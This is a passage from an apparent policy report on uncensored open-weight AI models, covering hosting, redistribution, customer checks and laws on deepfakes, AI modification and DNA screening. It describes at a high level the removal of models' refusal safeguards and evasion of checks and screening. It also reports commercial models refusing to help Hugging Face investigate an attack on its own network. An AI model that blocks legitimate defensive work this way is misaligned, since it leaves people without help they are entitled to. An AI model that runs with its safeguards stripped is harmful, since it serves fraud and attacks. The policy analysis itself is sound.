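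Hugging Face could instead judge models by their behaviour and remove any that answered too many harmful requests. Uploaders couldn't get around this rule by changing a filename. But the rule would also apply to base models that never had refusal training, including ones that Mistral and EleutherAI published for ordinary research. It might even apply to the official GLM-5.3, which refused none of Irregular's simulated attacks. Hugging Face would then have to remove one of the most capable open-weight models or explain why an altered copy that behaves much the same is worse.

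### The argument over hosting uncensored models

George Kurtz of CrowdStrike told Stokel-Walker that uncensored models were "certainly problematic". Alan Woodward, the Surrey cybersecurity expert, wants people to have "some conversations" with Hugging Face about offering these models to everyone. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Woodward also accepts that they are effective tools for professionals who investigate vulnerabilities.

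The developer of the automated tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it only "turns a model into an answering machine". He says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits don't justify the risk, especially as nobody can control a model after its release. One of the researchers behind the 2024 work that led to the technique would like people to study ways of customising models that don't remove every safeguard, 何 reports.

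Without records of private use, nobody can check the claim about legitimate demand or Flick's view of the risk. The proposal for partial customisation would suit a novelist or security tester who needs help with one subject, but it wouldn't affect the thousands of uncensored models that already exist.

Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, may soon have to decide the policy. It agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and said Nvidia's engineers could help improve safety and model evaluation, but he didn't mention uncensored models.

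Nvidia can afford far more moderators than Hugging Face could, and a scandal might do it more harm. But Nvidia also sells the chips that run open models and is the largest contributor of models to the site. Any rule that made publishing harder would work against that business, so the change of owner could lead to stricter moderation or to none.

### Why copies outlast the original

A compressed copy is a complete model, so it keeps working after Hugging Face deletes the original.

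Even when nobody disputes that files are harmful, a platform may remove them only after many people have downloaded them. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a November 2026 case in which a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face and found five that contained hidden malicious code. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and one copy was still available from another service. Two of the five had been advertised as uncensored, so people looking for such models run some risk themselves. Scanning found the malicious files, but it is harder to detect that a model doesn't refuse harmful requests, because someone usually has to run the model and read its answers.

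Deleting originals one at a time is therefore slow and leaves most of the supply in place. Platforms would have fewer targets if they focused on the large redistributors. The table shows the five largest that 10a Labs found.

| Redistributor | Uncensored copies | Share of all such copies | Uncensored share of the account's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2,905 | 36% | 80% |
| Second | 936 | 11% | 74% |
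| Third | 364 | 4% | 6% |
| Fourth | 218 | 3% | 45% |
| Fifth | 127 | 2% | Low |

The second-largest account and its models have disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data, taking 936 copies offline at once. It isn't clear whether Hugging Face or the owner removed them. Deleting the third-largest account would mostly remove unrelated models, since 94 percent of its output has nothing to do with uncensored ones. Hugging Face could instead tell the large redistributors to stop converting models whose makers advertise them as having no safeguards. The largest redistributor takes requests from the public, so it could start by refusing requests for such models.

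Other people could take over the work, because compressing a model is largely automatic, but a newcomer would need time to rebuild a collection of thousands of models and become known for it. The effect on use might also be smaller than these shares suggest, because compressed models made up only about a tenth of the downloads Sokhansanj counted.

Hosts other than Hugging Face matter too. About 43 percent of the applications 10a Labs found mention the most popular installation service in their instructions, while 14 percent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Casual use would probably fall more if that service stopped offering Hartford's models by default than if Hugging Face deleted hundreds of obscure ones.

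GitHub, which hosts the applications' code, has less control over the models. In a submission to the Australian regulator eSafety, published in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), GitHub said its file size limits make it a poor place to host models. It argued that it couldn't enforce many of the proposed duties because it doesn't host the models directly. That is a reasonable objection to duties on models, but GitHub can still remove an application whose code or description shows it is for fraud.

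### What happened when Civitai changed its rules

The best evidence on mass removal of models comes from Civitai. Under pressure from payment companies, it banned models of real people in May 2025 and deleted at least 50,000 of them. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. 404 Media identified them using a list from two researchers at the University of Zurich.

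By those figures, about one in ten of the deleted models reappeared on the most obvious alternative site. Others probably moved to private groups or smaller websites where nobody has counted them, and anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using it. Even so, a casual user looking in the usual places would have found far fewer models. Hugging Face could have made the ban more effective by blocking the same files, since exact copies are easy to recognise. The company didn't respond when 404 Media asked about its plans.

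Payment companies could pressure Civitai because it took money from its users. They have much less power over redistributors who work for free. They could also pressure the firms that sell uncensored chatbots, but they act in their own commercial interest and may cut off lawful sexual or political content along with the abuse.

### Checking the customers of hosted models

GLM-5.3 is too large for almost any home computer, so most people who want an uncensored version have to rent computers or pay a firm to run it for them. Tech Against Terrorism argues that such firms should make proportionate checks on customers who use altered models on a large scale. A firm could ask these customers who they are, keep records of their use and investigate accounts that seem to be attacking many targets. Researchers and small businesses that use the models less would face lighter checks.

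Checks would also flag many innocent people. In an invented example, a firm has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 are criminals, and its checks flag 90 percent of the criminals and 5 percent of everyone else. The firm would flag 90 criminals and 4,995 other customers, or about 55 innocent people for each criminal. Closing every flagged account would be absurd, but asking those customers for more information might be acceptable.

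Criminals can get around this by using a stolen account, as one attacker in Anthropic's 2026 report did, or by finding a firm in a country that requires no checks. They can also choose a firm that keeps no record of requests by default, such as the start-up that sells the uncensored GLM-5.3.

Customer checks don't reach people who run a smaller model on their own machine, who don't need an account with anyone. Checks are therefore most useful for the largest and most capable models, where they are most needed, but they will become less useful as small models improve.

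### What stricter controls cost legitimate users

Safeguards can hinder defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face's security team asked leading commercial models to help analyse an attack on the company's network. An AI agent system had broken in and carried out tens of thousands of automated actions, according to *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026). The team had to send the models large numbers of the attacker's real commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

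The team ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. According to *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (华, 2026), the team used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job that would normally have taken days. Running the model privately also kept stolen passwords and other evidence within the company.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had a reason to publicise this case. The case is still strong evidence that defenders need a capable model they can run themselves. It is much weaker evidence for hosting uncensored models, because Z.ai's ordinary release of GLM-5.2 worked without alteration. A hospital or law firm that wants to keep records private can usually use an unaltered model too. Limits on publishing weights would hurt these users far more than removing altered copies would.

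Some researchers need the altered copies. People who study how refusals work have to switch refusals off, and Tech Against Terrorism got the two uncensored models in its benchmark from public websites. Security testers need altered models when an ordinary one won't write an attack that they have permission to try. A host could keep the most capable altered models available but ask for a name and a reason before each download. Hugging Face already lets uploaders set conditions on access. Testers would give up some privacy, and a few would refuse, but most could carry on working. A fraudster satisfied with a small model could still get one anonymously elsewhere.

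## Laws and purchase checks that reach individuals

Hugging Face can ask people for a name before they download a model, but only governments can fine or imprison them. Legislators have written most AI law with large companies in mind. The laws that reach a person working alone mostly punish a specific act, such as publishing a sexual deepfake. Others apply to the seller of something the person needs, such as made-to-order DNA.

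### The EU's threshold for people who modify models

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that trained it. Providers must document the model, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its provider must also assess and reduce that risk. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

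Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), someone who modifies another party's model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission assumes the change is significant when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

A common way to estimate that computing is:

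operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights. The table applies the formula to a model with 8 billion parameters, a size favoured by many people who modify models. The costs are based on the chip and the $2 hourly price that Denain and Wu used, with the chip running at a quarter of its peak speed.

| | Tokens | Operations | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
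| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | $1.6 million |
| EU threshold for a modifier | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 | $540,000 |
| A typical small fine-tuning job | 10 million | 4.8 × 10^17 | $1 |

The fine-tuning job falls short of the threshold by a factor of 500,000. A real project would cost more than a dollar because people make mistakes and repeat runs, but no plausible number of repeats would bring it up to the threshold.

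Many developers don't publish how much computing they used. According to Freshfields, if a modifier can't find out or estimate the figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. The lower threshold is still about 70,000 times the computing used in the fine-tuning job in the table.

Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. It describes the threshold as a general presumption within a case-by-case assessment, which might leave room to treat a small but dangerous modification as significant. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is narrower and says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they pass the one-third mark. On either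 reading, someone who removes a chatbot's refusals at home is very unlikely to become a provider, and so is a redistributor who compresses the result, since compressing it involves no training.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of danger, since removing refusals takes very little. But a low threshold would have required every hospital and hobbyist who adapted a model to do a provider's paperwork, including a summary of training data, which wouldn't prevent fraud. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk are more relevant to uncensored models. A person working alone could hardly meet these duties, so extending them to modifiers would amount to a ban on modifying the most capable models.

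### What the American proposals would reach

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI by early December 2026, none of them law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would let the government block dangerous models. They are mainly about the companies that train those models:

| Proposal | Main requirement | Likely effect on independents |
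|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Government evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Little direct effect |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Fewer powerful models to modify, if the government refuses approval for open weights |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Depends on whether a modifier counts as a developer |

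The last column is an inference from each proposal's requirements for developers. The indirect effect could be large, because independents depend on companies for nearly all their models' capability. A government can also order a company to withdraw a closed model, as the Trump administration did with Claude Fable 5 in June, but no such order can recall weights people have already downloaded.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, might reach further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. A ban based on what a system can do could apply to someone running a copy at home as well as to the company that made it. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. If so, it would affect far more independent tinkerers than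 the other three, though police would have trouble finding most of them.

### British offences that cover the tool itself

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence depends on what the tool is for, however little computing went into it. The definition of a tool includes programs, electronic information and services, so it covers a small add-on as well as a complete model. The offence also applies to British nationals who do these things abroad.

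Parliament has passed this offence, but a minister has to set its start date by regulation, and it still wasn't in force in late July 2026. Creating, possessing or sharing the images was already illegal. But according to the government's May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, an offender could train a model on pictures of a particular child and pass it on without the model itself being illegal. The factsheet also says offenders make "significant profits" from selling such models, whereas the Internet Watch Foundation mostly saw skilled makers working for praise.

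The factsheet says the offence won't criminalise AI developers. They have no exemption as such, but the offence covers only tools made or adapted for creating abuse images. A company that trains a general image model should be safe. A harder case would be a hobbyist who publishes a model for adult pornography and then learns that people on abuse forums recommend it. Ministers can allow organisations to possess these tools for testing, but an independent researcher without that permission would risk prosecution.

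A second offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers tools for making fake intimate images, known as nudification tools. It has been in force since 29 June 2026 and carries up to three years in prison. It applies to making, adapting or supplying such a tool, but not to possessing one. The court asks whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the accused made or supplied the tool for that use. An uploader may get around a website's rule about stated purpose by deleting two words from a filename, but a court could also look at the training pictures, the sample images and the forum where the uploader advertised the file.

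The accused has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool on someone without consent. A company that runs a service can check photographs and close accounts, but someone who publishes weights loses control of them at once, so it isn't clear what steps a court would accept from them, short of not publishing. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, gives police guidance on the new offence.

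Users can also commit a crime without making a tool. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force, on 6 February 2026, the offences of creating a fake intimate image of an adult and asking someone else to create one. Someone who uses a nudify app can therefore be prosecuted even if the app's owner is abroad.

### American prosecutions over deepfakes

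The main American federal law on sexual deepfakes, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, punishes people who publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. It doesn't punish making an image and keeping it, and it apparently doesn't cover publishing an add-on, because an add-on is a tool for making images and contains none. The anonymous maker of the add-ons for undressing members of Congress might therefore be committing an offence in Britain but not under this American law.

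The first conviction under the Take It Down Act came in April 2026, when James Strahler of Ohio pleaded guilty. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* reports that he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. He created over 700 images and posted them to a website for child abuse material. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he was sentenced to 15 years.

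The Take It Down Act can explain only part of Strahler's sentence. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, so the police would have had a serious case against him under older laws. Another Ohio man was sentenced to 14 years under older child pornography laws. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison*, he had distributed real abuse images and used AI to alter pictures of children he had access to.

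The Take It Down Act matters more where no older federal crime clearly applies. In May 2026, the FBI arrested a 51-year-old man in New Jersey and a 20-year-old man in Texas. Prosecutors accuse them of publishing deepfakes of about 140 women in total. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* describes about 470 albums, with millions of views for the older man's and nearly a million for the younger man's. The alleged victims include celebrities, politicians and people the younger man knew. Each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

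Prosecutors counted only material published since about 19 May 2025, the day the act became law. The alleged publication went on for a year before the two arrests, which suggests that the law doesn't stop such images quickly. The act also requires websites to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, which may help a victim more than a prosecution would. The Federal Trade Commission takes complaints about sites that don't comply.

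None of these British or American image offences covers removing a chatbot's refusals.

### Screening orders for DNA

An amateur biologist who wants a particular gene usually has to buy it from a company that makes DNA to order. In DNA synthesis screening, the company compares the ordered sequence with sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for ordering it. If either check raises a concern, a specialist reviews the order and may ask the customer for more information, refuse the order or report it.

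The company needs to check both the sequence and the customer. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may order the same sequence, so the company can tell them apart only by their identity and purpose. A respectable address is little evidence of what a customer is making. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would have looked like an ideal customer because he was an Army biodefense researcher.

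Whether a company has to do any of this depends on where it is and who is paying:

| Place | Rule |
|---|---|
| United States | A 2024 White House framework told researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screen. An executive order of May 2025 called for its revision or replacement. |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 recommended screening orders and customers but didn't require it. |
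| European Union | The Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needed the agreement of the European Parliament and member governments. |

The American framework for synthetic DNA purchases works through research grants, so a university risks its funding if it buys from a careless supplier, but a hobbyist has no grant to lose. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would instead put the duty on sellers. It would therefore reach every amateur who buys synthetic DNA in the United States, even though it has no special provisions for amateurs. Although it isn't an AI bill, it may have more practical effect on independents than any other federal proposal of 2026.

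Many DNA companies already screen voluntarily, and some won't sell to private individuals at all. That pushes amateurs towards community laboratories, where a director can vouch for them. But the voluntary system has serious gaps. Some sellers don't take part, and screening costs money, which puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Each company sees only its own orders. Benchtop machines could also let customers make DNA themselves and avoid company screening, unless manufacturers build checks into the machines.

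Even companies that screen orders can miss disguised ones. In a test that MIT researchers arranged with the FBI's knowledge, 36 of 38 suppliers filled disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The fragments were harmless by themselves, and using them would have taken considerable skill, but the result suggests that screening in 2023 mostly stopped careless buyers.

Screening software can also miss dangerous proteins designed with AI, because it looks for resemblance to known threats and AI design tools can propose ones that look different but may work the same way. A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in October 2025 that screening programs had missed many such toxin designs. After suppliers updated the software, most of the programs caught nearly all the designs that seemed most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so the test did not show that any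 of the designs would work as a weapon.

Screening is still one of the better controls on individuals, because it applies at a point where they need someone else's help.

### Amateur genetic work in Germany and the United States

Screening covers only what people buy. What they may do at home varies much more between countries.

Germany requires anyone who does genetic engineering to work in a facility that the authorities have registered or licensed, even if the organism is harmless. The facility must have a qualified project leader and a safety officer. The sale of home genetic engineering kits worried the German government in January 2017, and officials warned that anyone who used one outside such a facility could be fined up to €50,000. Anyone who releases a modified organism without permission can be imprisoned for up to three years. An amateur in Germany can therefore break the law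 by doing an experiment at home that would be legal in the United States.

Since January 2020, California has required companies that sell gene therapy kits in the state to say on their websites and packaging that the kits aren't for self-administration. The law was a response to self-experimenters such as Josiah Zayner, but it applies to sellers, so a buyer who ignores the label doesn't break it. The US Food and Drug Administration had already warned in 2017 that selling gene therapies for self-administration was illegal.

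The United States requires no general federal licence to alter harmless organisms at home. Safety rules from the National Institutes of Health apply mainly to institutions it funds. A few cities go further. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required permits for work with recombinant DNA since the 1970s. Federal law is stricter about dangerous material. Anyone who possesses certain listed pathogens and toxins must register, and possessing a biological agent without a peaceful justification can bring up to ten years in prison, even if the person has not used it.

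Germany's approach gives inspectors an address and someone to hold responsible, which would have helped at Reedley. But it works only for people who register, and someone who ignored the rule in Germany would be as hard to find as someone working legally in the United States. The rule also stops a great deal of harmless teaching and tinkering. The American approach concentrates on dangerous work, but it leaves nobody clearly in charge when a strange laboratory is found in a warehouse or garage.

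### Enforcing the rules across borders

The Ohio and New Jersey defendants lived in the country that charged them. A model's maker, however, may live in one country, publish on a website in another and have users in many more. Britain can prosecute its own nationals for what they do abroad, but to arrest a foreign uploader it would usually need help from another government, which may have no equivalent offence.

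The police also have to identify the offender. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) covers Strahler's guilty plea but also reports experts' warnings that AI abuse cases are becoming harder to prosecute. Offenders who post images leave more traces than those who keep them private.

Hosts are easier to find than uploaders. Under both British tool offences, a host that didn't know it was storing an illegal tool avoids liability if it removes the tool promptly once it knows. A good report from a victim or charity gives the host that knowledge, so it can lose this protection if it leaves the tool up. This gives British law some effect on anonymous uploaders abroad if the host has staff or business in Britain or prefers to comply.

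### Free expression, and whether to punish possession

Courts may treat a published model as speech, a problem for restricting models that doesn't arise with pathogens. American appeals courts have held that the First Amendment can protect computer code, since programmers use it to communicate ideas. That argument is weaker for model weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read. But researchers publish weights so that others can check and build on their work, and a ban would interfere with that.

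Protection for code isn't absolute either. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against a website that had published a program for defeating the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that the program was partly speech but found that the law targeted what the program did. Defenders of a ban on tools that remove a model's safeguards would probably make the same argument. Opponents could reply that a copyright owner has a right to protect a film, but nobody has a similar right to stop a person's own computer from answering a question.

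In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on realistic computer-made child abuse images that involved no real child. Prosecutors can still use obscenity law, as they did against Strahler. But in February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin, relying on an older ruling about private possession, dismissed a charge against a man for possessing obscene AI-made images of children in his home. The judge let charges of producing and distributing such images go ahead, and the government appealed the dismissal. A US version of Britain's ban on possessing image generators might face a similar challenge.

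Punishing only harmful use would avoid most of these objections. A novelist, a security tester and a curious teenager could all keep an uncensored chatbot, and the police wouldn't need to inspect anyone's computer to see which version they had. Fraud, extortion and hacking are already crimes, whatever tool the criminal uses. But punishment comes after someone has been hurt, and only if investigators find the offender.

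Whether it makes sense to punish possession depends on the tool. It does for a model trained to reproduce the likeness of one abused child, because every use harms her again and no lawful purpose justifies keeping the model outside an authorised test. It also does for a dangerous pathogen, which may have legitimate uses but could cause irreversible harm if it escaped even once. It makes much less sense for a general chatbot that no longer refuses harmful requests, because the chatbot has many lawful users and its worst uses mostly require further criminal acts.

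Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply a program or electronic data in the belief that someone is likely to use it for hacking, with a maximum sentence of two years. A court could apply that to a model whose maker advertises it for breaking into strangers' computers. Prosecutors would have to prove what the maker believed, which is harder if the download page says "for authorised security testing only".
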